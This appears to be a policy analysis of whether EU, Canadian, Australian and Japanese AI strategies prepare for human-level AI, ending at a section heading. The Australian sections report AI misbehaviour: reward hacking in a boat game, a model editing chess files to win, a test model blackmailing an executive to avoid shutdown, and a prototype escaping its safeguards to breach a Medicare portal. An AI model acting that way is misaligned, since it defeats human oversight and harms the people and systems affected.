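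AI chips also become outdated quickly, and the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. Splitting the project into phases should limit the problem, because EuroHPC intends to update the technology before it confirms the second phase. Buying computing time also leaves part of the risk with the operators, who own the chips. But another delay in the EU budget would postpone the newer equipment too.

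For an AGI project, the lack of a leading European laboratory would be a bigger obstacle than the chips. McNeil describes the French company Mistral as having fallen behind both OpenAI and Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. Mistral already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres, so the European company most likely to attempt a giant training run may not need a gigafactory for it. In its June report, the Commission described European providers as "struggling to work at the frontier". It plans to help them with investment funds, easier public procurement and a drive to attract researchers, but these measures would take years to produce a rival to OpenAI.

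When the call opened, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that access to computing power on this scale was "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates". That is a good reason to have more computing capacity, but it does not indicate who will use it or how capable the resulting models need to be.

### The case without human-level AI

The gigafactory project can make sense even if AI never reaches human level. Start-ups would still want somewhere to train specialised models, hospitals would prefer to keep some data under European law, and companies would need chips to run their models. A European model a year or two behind the best can still be worth having for these purposes. The project does assume that AI will keep improving enough for firms to want much more computing power around 2030, and that big shared centres will remain a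 sensible way to supply it.

The first phase is a fairly cautious bet on those assumptions. It commits €1 billion of EU money and at least as much from member states, and the EU can see how many customers it attracts before paying for the expansion. The second phase is harder to justify in advance. If most early customers are American cloud companies, that will show European demand is too small, and the EU would do better to stop at the smaller size.

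As an attempt to build AGI, however, the gigafactories are too small, too widely shared and probably too late. On Metaculus, the median date for a first "weakly general" system is September 2027, about a year before any of the sites is likely to open. If such a system arrived by then, it would almost certainly come from a company outside the EU. The gigafactories might then be worth more than their planners expected, because human-level AI needs chips to run as well as to train, and every additional copy needs more of them. The June slides already describe offering customers both open-source and proprietary models. Europe would still need an open model good enough to be worth running, or a foreign company willing and legally able to let its model run there.

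## Does Canada's AI strategy expect human-level AI?

The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known by its subtitle, *AI for All*, does not use the words "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level" or "superintelligence" anywhere in its 50 pages. It also gives no date for when such AI might arrive, though a few passages hint at much more capable AI. By comparison, the EU's AI Continent plan mentions AGI twice. The Canadian government can't have overlooked the subject, because witnesses had warned members of Parliament (MPs) about superintelligence over the previous winter, and one MP had asked the responsible minister what he would do about it.

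### How Canada arrived at *AI for All*

In 2017, Canada became the first country to launch a national AI strategy, according to a June 2026 interim report by the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology. The strategy mainly funded research, with C$125 million for institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton and their scientists.

The government later tried to regulate AI through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, tabled in June 2022. The bill would have put duties on the makers and operators of "high-impact" systems, and the government then proposed extending it to general-purpose systems. Neither category depended on AI approaching human level. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Canada still has no comprehensive AI law.

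Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in 2025, started work on a new strategy. A public consultation drew more than 11,000 submissions, and the 28 experts on a task force reported on subjects including safety, skills, infrastructure and adoption. Solomon told MPs on 5 February 2026 that officials had used AI to get through the submissions in eight days instead of eight months or more, and that he had read the task force's reports himself (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence, Number 026*, 2026).

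Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, quoted a letter in which 160 critics complained of a short deadline and a survey that put business interests first. If they were right about the survey, people probably wrote mostly about growth because they were asked about it, so the submissions are a poor guide to what Canadians think about human-level AI.

### Adoption as the route to benefits

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched *AI for All* on 4 June 2026. The strategy argues that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they trust it enough to use it, and that the benefits will stay in Canada only if Canadians control enough of the technology. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government wants to raise that to 60% by 2034. It expects adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 and hopes to support a 3% rise in GDP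 through higher labour productivity.

Some of these figures are doubtful. The number of new jobs is "up to" 250,000 in the list of targets but "over" 250,000 in the chapter on skills. The government equates the 3% gain with nearly $200 billion, but 3% of Canada's annual GDP of a little over $3 trillion is about $100 billion. The two amounts could be consistent if the larger one adds up several years of gains, but the strategy contains no explanation and no date for the GDP target.

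Even so, the figures give a good idea of how capable the planners expect AI to be. The planners cite forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year even without the strategy. Over the eight years to 2034, that compounds to between 2% and 9%, and the strategy might add another 3%. These gains would be very good for an ordinary technology, but surprisingly small if general AI arrived in November 2030, the median Metaculus forecast. That date is almost four years before the deadline for getting 60% of firms to use AI.

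The jobs target has the same problem. A quarter of a million jobs is a little over 1% of Canadian employment, and the government gives no matching estimate of the jobs AI might eliminate. It acknowledges that entry-level roles are shrinking and promises retraining and better statistics. The Senate's human rights committee, which studied the question between February and May 2026, was less optimistic. In its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it found the evidence on the net effect on jobs inconclusive and warned of fewer openings for young people.

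To address the displacement of workers, the government wants companies to design "pro-worker" AI that adds to human expertise. It cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 80% of workers said AI had improved their performance. But the OECD carried out the survey in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and asked people who still had jobs. It is also hard to see how Canada would influence the design of models that Canadians mostly buy from American companies. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government complains that foreign AI products can shape Canadian lives without reflecting Canadian priorities.

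Carney took the same position in his launch speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. He called AI the defining technology of the era. The risks he listed were deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation, loss of privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers.

### Passages that point further

Three passages in *AI for All* do suggest that the authors had more powerful systems in mind.

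The strategy's frankest statement is in its conclusion, where the government concedes that "AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate" and promises to keep reviewing the plan. This does not count as a mention of AGI, since fast progress could lead to AGI or only to better chatbots. The promise of review is too vague to count as a policy measure, because it has no timetable and no specific trigger, such as a model passing some threshold of ability.

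A commitment in the safety chapter comes closer to a matching measure, because its stated reason for acting is the capability of the AI. The government says it will work with frontier AI companies and international partners to protect Canadians and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". However, the commitment has no budget or deadline of its own, and "advanced" need not mean more advanced than the models of June 2026, which could already break into computer systems. The same list of actions includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and evaluate models.

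The third passage is a one-page profile of two organisations, Cohere and LawZero. Cohere is a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. The Canadian government counts it among a handful of "frontier" developers in the world, which somewhat overstates its position. According to the profile itself, Cohere's main advantage is that it can handle sensitive data securely.

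The closest Canada's AI strategy comes to mentioning human-level AI is its description of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero is developing AI to oversee the agents that leading laboratories deploy. According to the government, its mission puts Canada at the centre of efforts to ensure that "increasingly capable AI remains aligned with human interests". "Increasingly capable" has no upper limit, and such a project makes most sense if people may one day struggle to control AI. But the passage describes LawZero's purpose, and does not show whether ministers share Bengio's expectations.

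The profile appears in the chapter on building up Canadian companies, where the government says that safety research could yield world-leading solutions if "scaled commercially". Ministers promise to support research on Canadian models with safety "at their core", but do not specify how much they will spend. In the strategy, the government praises Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, for helping to invent AI, but does not mention their warnings about it.

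In its AI strategy, the government treats public fear of AI as a problem of trust. It reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and in the same paragraph concludes that low literacy and low trust are "the binding constraints" on adoption. It proposes training and safeguards as the remedy, and does not consider whether those Canadians might be right.

This makes the strategy's omission of AGI harder to interpret. *AI for All* has a chapter on protecting Canadians that could easily have discussed human-level AI. But a government that thinks fear is holding back adoption has a reason to avoid the word "superintelligence", whatever it privately expects.

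### What witnesses told MPs

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics opened a study of AI in the autumn of 2025. Its *Evidence, Number 020* (2025) records testimony on 1 December from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety firm Conjecture. Leahy said leading scientists, whom he did not name, estimated that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or sooner. Alfour spoke of worrying systems in the next three to ten years.

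They began by arguing that companies cannot fully explain or predict what their AI models do, because engineers train the models on huge amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Laboratories are also using AI to do more of their AI research. Leahy argued that if a system became able to build better systems by itself, it might already be too late to intervene.

Leahy's definition of superintelligence also required that it be able to act beyond human control. The definition therefore assumes an answer to a question that other researchers still dispute, which is whether people could control such a system. Without that condition, the conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence needs a separate argument.

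The Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy objected that Canada would fall behind if it stopped alone. Alfour replied that no country could control a superintelligence, so Canada would lose nothing by refusing to build one. But he wanted an international agreement on the steps towards it, such as data centres and hacking tools. These have legitimate uses, and a country that restricted them on its own would put itself at a disadvantage while others went ahead.

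On 26 January 2026 the committee heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada. The committee's *Evidence, Number 024* (2026) records him saying that smarter-than-human AI was possible in two to five years, a range he attributed to company heads, other experts and engineers who had left the laboratories. Michael Barrett, another Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action. Tessari L'Allié conceded that scams, cyberattacks and harmful chatbots did not in themselves justify an effort by the whole government, but said they mattered because of where they were heading and because a global agreement could take many years to negotiate. Barrett thought the government might first have to address existing harms, such as deepfakes.

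The point about lead times is the strongest part of this testimony, since it holds even if the forecasts are several years too early. The dates are weaker evidence because all three witnesses work for organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced AI and were mostly repeating other people's estimates. Hardy remarked that other witnesses had been very positive about the technology.

### What the minister answered

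Solomon appeared on 5 February, after what Thériault counted as ten requests. Thériault asked what measures he would take to manage artificial superintelligence. The minister replied that Hinton and Bengio were concerned, that Richard Sutton in Alberta had "a slightly different view", and that there was "not necessarily a lot of consensus". He said the government's job was to be neither cheerleader nor doomsayer and to find a pragmatic way to use AI safely, and that this was why Canada had a safety institute and would have new laws on privacy and data.

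Sutton is a poor example of an expert who doubts human-level AI. He has spent much of his career trying to understand how to build it, and in 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a company that aims to create AGI. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio mainly about whether people should fear it. Thériault made a similar distinction when he told Solomon that experts differed about how much time was left but agreed that there was a risk. He overstated the agreement, but he described the dispute better than the minister did.

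Thériault then asked how Canada was preparing for large cyberattacks that AI carries out mostly by itself. Solomon pointed to Bill C-8, a cybersecurity bill, and to support for Canadian quantum computing firms. Quantum research may help with future code-breaking, but it has little to do with an AI agent that finds ordinary software flaws. The June strategy's passage on frontier companies was a more direct answer.

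The last question was whether Solomon would recommend a pause in developing generative AI and AGI, and work with other countries to avoid losing control in a race to superintelligence. With time running out, the chair asked for close to a one-word answer. Solomon did not say yes or no, but said that Canada had invested $50 million in the safety institute and that safety was "top of mind" in the strategy.

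The exchange is weak evidence of what the government expects. Solomon mentioned AGI reluctantly, saying that people often asked him about it, and offered no view on whether or when it would arrive. He did present the safety institute as a response to the question about superintelligence. The other half of his answer was privacy law, which Canada would need with or without superintelligence.

### What the Senate recommended

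The Senate's social affairs committee went further than the minister. Its interim report has glossary entries for AGI and superintelligence, where both are described as "hypothetical". The committee reports that many experts, including inventors of critical AI technologies, warned it that AI approaching superintelligence "poses an existential threat to humanity". It also says that if AI became cheaper than human workers, mass unemployment could shrink the tax base and endanger the social safety net. *AI for All* contains no similar discussion.

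The senators' seven recommendations are more conventional. They include better AI literacy, faster adoption, preparation of the labour market and protection for Canadian data, and none mentions superintelligence. The most relevant is the fifth, a comprehensive AI law with rigorous testing before release, an independent regulator and the precautionary principle. In Canada, that principle means that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone decisions where harm could be serious or irreversible. The government would therefore not have to wait for Hinton and Sutton to agree, which would answer Solomon's point about consensus.

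The senators left emergency planning for superintelligence to later phases of their study. They were "encouraged" by how much of the government's strategy matched their own report, which they had prepared separately.

### What the government has done since

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon responded that the government was following the situation closely and that solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). Two weeks later, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, while the United States rejected any push for regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Joining the call was somewhat difficult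 diplomatically for a country so dependent on American technology, but the call falls far short of the treaty that the witnesses wanted.

| Request in Parliament | Who made it | Closest government step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction risk | Leahy | None in *AI for All* |
| Pursue an international agreement to ban or restrict it | Leahy, Alfour, Tessari L'Allié | Joint call for stronger oversight, September 2026 |
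| Prevent its development in Canada | Leahy, Alfour | None in *AI for All* |
| Protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks | Tessari L'Allié | Bill C-8; planned work with frontier companies |
| Test AI before release, under an independent regulator | Senate social affairs committee | Bill C-34, which would create a regulator for social media and chatbots |

Bill C-34, which the government introduced six days after the strategy, deals mainly with harmful content and children's access to social media. The senators welcomed it but noted that it was not meant to regulate AI in general.

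Parliament may yet examine the question more closely. MPs from several parties are interested in a permanent House committee on AI (Legree, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*). The senators have until 31 December 2026 to deliver their final report.

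## Why did Australia drop mandatory AI guardrails and then return to binding rules?

Australia and Canada each let a plan for binding AI rules lapse, but only Australia has since announced another. In September 2024 Anthony Albanese's Labor government proposed "mandatory guardrails", legal duties for organisations that build or use risky AI. By December 2025 it had dropped them and was relying on existing laws, largely because it wanted investment and higher productivity. In November 2026 it announced new duties for frontier AI companies, less than two months after the public learned that an OpenAI model had broken into a government website. Ministers became much more worried about AI over those two years, but they did not base either set of rules on an expectation of human-level AI.

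### The guardrails of 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its proposals paper, which contained ten guardrails, on 5 September 2024, when Ed Husic was industry minister. Organisations would have had to take responsibility for compliance, manage risks, look after their data, test their systems and make sure a person could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, let them challenge the results, share information with other firms in the supply chain and keep records. The last guardrail was a conformity assessment to check that a system met the other nine.

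The department wanted these duties to cover AI in high-risk uses and general-purpose models. It would identify high-risk uses by the possible harm to people's rights, health or legal position, or to society more widely. It wanted to include general-purpose models because it believed nobody could foresee everything people would do with them, so a list of risky uses would always miss some.

That reason, like the EU's legal category, has little to do with how close AI is to human ability. The paper came closest to addressing capability when it asked the public how to decide which general-purpose models were high-risk. One suggestion was a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations in training, and another was to ask a scientific panel. Such a threshold measures ability only roughly and becomes easier to reach as chips improve.

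The department also offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. The government could amend existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law that existing regulators would apply, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The choice mattered most for general-purpose models. A medical regulator can oversee a diagnostic tool, but no existing regulator was clearly responsible for the developer of a model that hospitals, banks and schools all use.

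### What the senators wanted

The Senate had set up a committee on the adoption of AI in March 2024, and the committee delivered its final report that November. The first of its 13 recommendations was for a dedicated law covering the whole economy, the strongest of the department's three options. The committee wanted this law to define high-risk AI by general principles, with a list of examples. The third recommendation was to explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models, in that list. Most of the others dealt with workers' rights, payment for creative work, automated decisions by government, and support for Australian AI.

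Groups such as Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, had asked Parliament to prepare for catastrophic risks from future models. None of the 13 recommendations mentions these risks or AGI. The recommendation on general-purpose models would have covered the systems that worried these groups, but it would have applied the same duties to a model that could help design a pathogen as to one that could only write letters.

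Senators from the opposition Coalition dissented. They saw serious threats to cybersecurity, national security and democratic institutions, but did not want regulation to reduce jobs or productivity. In its response to the committee, the Australian Government (2026) noted that the Coalition had commented on all 13 recommendations without offering alternatives. David Pocock, an independent senator, added recommendations of his own, and the government addressed two of them under safety and regulation.

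### Why the government dropped the guardrails

Labor won the May 2025 election, and Husic lost his ministry soon after. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing the guardrails until ministers had reviewed where existing laws fell short. It considered AI-specific rules a last resort.

The Commission estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year, which is near the low end of the forecasts that Canada's planners cite. If AI develops that gradually, a government has time to watch for harms and fix the law afterwards, so the Commission's advice was consistent with its estimate. But the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI falls about halfway through the Commission's ten-year period.

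In October 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the industry department, published guidance with six recommended practices. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the approach of those years as voluntary guidance instead of a comprehensive AI Act.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the National AI Plan on 2 December. The plan does not mention the guardrails, even to explain what had happened to them. It states that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that each regulator will handle the harms in its own field.

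The rest of the plan suggests why. The department counted more than A$100 billion in possible investment in Australian data centres, and hoped the plan would give global investors "the confidence and certainty" to back Australia. It also wanted to reduce "regulatory friction" with other countries. Australia had just agreed to negotiate a technology deal with the United States, whose government disliked AI regulation. That may have been another reason, although the department does not say so.

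### AGI and other advanced AI in the plan

The plan mentions AGI only once, in a sentence that makes it a matter for national security agencies and their foreign partners. A few other passages would apply to much more capable AI. The department writes that AI is likely to create "new and unknown threats", and that safety research should help the government decide when and how to respond to advanced systems. It plans to consider how AI harms fit into the national crisis management framework. It also promises "decisive action" as "frontier AI systems emerge", and says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

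The promise to intervene is the most important of these, because it left room for the change of policy in 2026. But the department did not say what would show that more regulation was needed, such as a particular model ability or kind of accident. Existing regulators were supposed to report gaps in the law to the new AI Safety Institute. This works for a bank's lending software, because banks already have a regulator, but less well for a frontier model, because its developer has no Australian regulator to notice the gap.

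In the plan's chapters on work, the department assumes more modest AI. It says workers will need retraining and career support where AI "reshapes tasks rather than entire jobs", but it offers much less to people whose entire jobs disappear. It also expects Australian companies to do best with specialised products for fields such as health care, farming and mining. One of its examples is Harrison.ai, whose software checks chest X-rays for up to 124 findings in under 20 seconds. The department does not consider the possibility that a general system could threaten this strategy by reading X-rays equally well, along with every other kind of document.

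### Electricity and the internet

The government tabled its reply to the senators on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after their final report. By then it had already answered their main question, whether Australia should have an AI Act. It agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", but repeated that existing laws, including those on privacy, online safety, consumer protection and discrimination, would remain the foundation. It did not adopt a dedicated AI law, and offered the safety institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, as support for existing regulators.

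In the overview, the government compared AI with "electricity and the internet", technologies that can reshape productivity, business and public services. It did not repeat the plan's reference to AGI.

Comparing AI to electricity allows for enormous effects but implies that they will arrive slowly. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but the economist Paul David showed that American factories saw their main productivity gains only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt around electric motors. At that pace, existing regulators could learn as they went. The comparison also implies that AI will do what its users want, since electricity can kill people but does not try to get around safety devices.

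One existing regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), was already worried about newer models. APRA, which supervises banks and insurers, wrote to the industry at the end of April about possible "cyber threats from high capability AI frontier models such as Anthropic Mythos", according to Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026). It threatened enforcement action against firms that managed AI risks badly.

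The letter is partial evidence for the government's approach, since APRA acted quickly under existing laws. But APRA could only tell banks to defend themselves. Because Anthropic is not a bank, APRA had no power to make it test a model before release or report an accident.

### Charlton's warning

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, gave the government's most serious account of advanced AI in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney in July 2026. He said the defining question was "whether humans remain in control of what AI does" and described the main danger as misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

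His examples grew more worrying. In 2016 an AI that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race. In 2025 a leading model that was losing at chess changed the files that recorded the positions of the pieces, forcing its opponent to resign. In another test, a model managed the email of a fictional company, and the messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials.

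Researchers had designed the last test to tempt the model, as Charlton acknowledged, so the 96% does not show how often models would behave this way in an ordinary office. All three cases show systems pursuing their goals in ways nobody had asked for, and the later two required much more planning than the first.

Charlton also argued that governments must respond to some risks before they can fully prove them, because "by the time the evidence is undeniable" it may be too late. The Productivity Commission had recommended almost the opposite. The two positions depend on different assumptions about how harm would arrive. Waiting for gaps in the law to appear does little harm if AI causes a series of small accidents, and the eventual rules will probably be better. But if the first serious failure is irreversible, the government can prevent it only by acting on laboratory evidence.

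His conclusions about regulation were less radical. He supported the existing approach, which he called "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors", and again compared AI with electricity. But he said unaligned AI should be kept out of critical infrastructure, and compared this to the rule that aircraft need a certificate before they fly. Australia had no such certificate for AI, and he did not propose one.

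In his speech, Charlton described one project whose stated purpose was to prepare for more capable systems. CSIRO, the national science agency, was studying how people could oversee and verify such systems at scale, with support from the safety institute. Charlton never named human-level AI, so the speech does not count as a mention of it.

### Binding rules for data centres and training data

Australia took its first step back towards binding rules on 15 July, when Albanese (2026) announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. The standards, which would mainly govern large data centres and the use of creative work for AI training, had little to do with misalignment.

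The next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. They would also have to use little water and pay for any extra water infrastructure. AI companies would need artists' consent before training on books, music, art or news. In a media release with the same title, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said they expected to legislate the standards early in 2027, after the prime minister discussed them with state leaders in August.

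An Office of AI began work the same day in the prime minister's department to design the standards and coordinate ministers' work on AI. Albanese compared this with how earlier governments organised policy on civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. The office could become useful if AI advanced quickly, because a problem that crosses several departments can otherwise wait a long time for someone to take charge. But given its stated tasks, it was not a response to expected human-level AI.

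Albanese did stress the speed of change. He regretted that governments had acted on social media a decade too late, and wanted to avoid the same mistake with AI. He cited new official research that found high graduate employment and growth in software work, and said AI should "support and create good jobs, not replace them". He also described his first job at a bank, where he had to persuade customers to try a cash machine. The story fits the digital-economy framing because new machines changed what bank staff did, and most of them moved on to other work over the years.

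White & Case's *Australian AI Update* treated the announcement as a reversal and concluded that the government now thought AI needed its own regulation. This is right about data centres and copyright, but goes too far if it means that Albanese wanted to control what AI models could do. He said that it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive away investment.

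The safety plan, published five days later, dealt with familiar harms. The Australian Government listed a digital duty of care for technology companies, better privacy law, workplace safety and new consumer protections. The duty of care would require AI companies to design their products for safety. Most of the other measures concerned uses of AI, such as shops setting prices by watching their customers, and would have had little effect on a frontier AI laboratory.

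### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, before the July announcements, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. According to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), the model was a prototype that got past its safeguards during training.

In July, Charlton urged Australia to get ahead of deceptive AI "while it's still confined to the testing lab". A model had already left the lab in June, on its way to an Australian government website, but the public did not learn of this until late September.

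The standards Albanese had announced in July would not have prevented the breach, which did not involve electricity, water or copyright. The 2024 guardrails might have helped, because they would have required developers of general-purpose models to manage risks and secure their systems. But the government would have had to pass and enforce them in under two years, and apply them to an unreleased prototype in another country.

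Albanese was already moving towards stronger controls on frontier AI when the news came out. Early that week he had joined the leaders of Canada, Norway, Singapore and other countries in a statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the leaders thought efforts to contain the risks were not keeping up with AI development. Albanese also called for the United States and China to agree on a pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control.

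The nuclear comparison implies far more dangerous AI than the electricity comparison does, because countries do not negotiate non-proliferation treaties for a technology that mainly threatens privacy and jobs. But Albanese did not forecast when AI would become that dangerous. The pact would also depend on two other governments, and President Donald Trump had just said he had no interest in a cautious approach.

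The day after the breach became public, Albanese called it "unacceptable" in a speech to the UN General Assembly and said AI was developing at a "furious pace", according to The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026). He added that Australia had been leading the way by setting its own standards. This overstated Australia's progress, because Parliament had not yet passed any of the standards and they were mostly about data centres.

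### The duties announced in November

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced binding safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular disclosures about each company's safety and security framework.

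The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This is the usual meaning of "frontier", and it sets no level of ability. The definition would cover the developer of a human-level system without any change to the law, but it would also cover whoever had the best model if AI stopped improving.

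The two sets of proposals differ in most other respects:

| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and users of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main reason for covering a model | Nobody can foresee all its uses | It is among the most advanced |
| Checks on compliance | Conformity assessment by the developer, another body or the government | Evaluation by independent outsiders |
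| People affected by AI decisions | A right to know about the AI and to challenge the result | Left to other laws |
| Who would enforce the rules | Depended on which of three options the government chose | A new regulator |

The November duties are much narrower than the guardrails. A bank that used AI to refuse loans would have had duties under the 2024 proposals, but the November duties don't apply to it unless it also builds frontier models. The new duties are probably stronger for the few companies they cover. Security controls "across all stages of development" would apply to a prototype in training, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

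Covering only companies that operate in Australia leaves a gap. OpenAI sells its products to Australians and presumably wants to keep doing so, which gives the regulator some power over it. A foreign laboratory with no Australian business could ignore the regulator, and its models could reach Australian websites just as easily. It is also unclear whether a company "operates" in Australia if it only publishes a model for anyone to download.

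### Present harm or expected capability?

The main reason for the duties was harm that had already happened. White describes them as the government's response to the Medicare breach, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) connects the announcement to a series of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also argued that the duties would build trust and attract investment. It had made a similar case in the National AI Plan for relying on existing laws. Both arguments could be true, since investors dislike heavy regulation as well as sudden bans after an accident.

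The duties may still prepare Australia well for more capable AI. The same day, the government released a review of how it handles AI cyber breaches and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. A company might have to report that a model had tried to deceive its testers, even if it had harmed nobody. Such reports would give officials some warning of what the next generation of models might do. Charlton had said in July that Australia needed this kind of early evidence.

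However, the recommendation commits ministers only to considering the idea. The duties also don't count as a matching measure under the test used here, because the stated reason for them is what current models have done. A government that expected human-level AI within a few years would probably want more than evaluation and reporting. It might want the power to block the release of a model that failed its evaluation, but none of the duties reported in November includes that power.

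The timing of the breach probably explains more than any forecast does. Between December 2025 and September 2026, ministers had the forecasts of AI company leaders, warnings from Australia's own safety experts and laboratory evidence of deception. In July, Albanese chose power supply and copyright as the subjects of his first binding AI rules. He announced rules for AI models less than seven weeks after Australians learned that one had hacked a government site. The September statement shows that he was already moving towards such rules, so the breach may only have brought the decision forward.

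The duties on frontier AI companies will have no legal force until Parliament passes a bill, which it never did for the guardrails of 2024. The government has promised legislation but set no date for introducing it. The standards for data centres are due in Parliament early in 2027.

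## Do Japan's AI law and plan prepare for human-level AI?

Japan has had an AI law since 2025, while Australia still has no bill for its binding AI rules. The Japanese law is meant to promote the technology, and companies that ignore it face no fines. Neither of the two national plans the cabinet has adopted under it mentions AGI or superintelligence. In autumn 2026, however, the government began work on binding duties for providers of the most capable models, partly because it worried that such AI might behave unexpectedly.

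### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*. Part of the act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*.

The purpose of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), cited here in the government's translation from Japanese Law Translation, is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy (Article 1). Article 2 defines AI as technology that can stand in for "human cognition, inference and judgement". That definition would cover simple systems such as spam filters as well as human-level AI, so it doesn't indicate how capable lawmakers expected AI to become.

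Articles 19 to 24 create an AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it and every other minister belongs to it. It drafts the national plan and coordinates policy, and under Article 25 it can request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments. Like Australia's Office of AI, it could save time if AI advanced suddenly. But ministers do not seem to debate AI at length there. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要* (2025), the meeting that approved the first plan lasted ten minutes.

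Companies' only real duty, under Article 7, is to cooperate with the government's measures, though they should also try to use AI actively in their business. Article 16 requires the government to follow AI trends, analyse cases where misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice. No article sets a penalty for refusing to answer questions or for ignoring the advice. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) warns companies against assuming they need not act, because official guidelines, which are also voluntary, fill in much of what the law leaves open.

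### Why Japan chose to promote AI

The main reason was that few people in Japan used AI. In its outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office cited a survey in which 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56% in China, 46% in the United States and 35% in Germany. Among companies, 47% used it in Japan and 85% in the United States. Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, roughly 1% of the American total.

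The outline also includes survey results that could have supported a stricter law. In 2023, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% believed that existing rules made it safe to use. The government presented this anxiety as a second reason to legislate, but it relied on the Criminal Code and industry-specific laws to deal with actual harm.

Japan's shrinking workforce makes AI even more attractive. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population fell by about a fifth, or 15 million people, in 30 years, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides, *ＡＩ政策の現状*. The slides cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to 12 million workers. Ministers in Canada and Australia promise that AI will support workers and not replace them, but Japanese officials can count replaced labour as a benefit,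 at least until machines can do more work than the missing workers would have done.

The government could also point to the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 as chair of the G7 group of rich democracies. Developers who follow the code are supposed to assess, among other things, whether their models could copy themselves or train other models. This is much closer to worries about losing control of AI than anything in the AI Promotion Act. Article 13 of the act links it to the code by requiring national guidelines that follow international norms. But a developer can ignore the code without any legal consequence in Japan.

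### The search for AGI in the two plans

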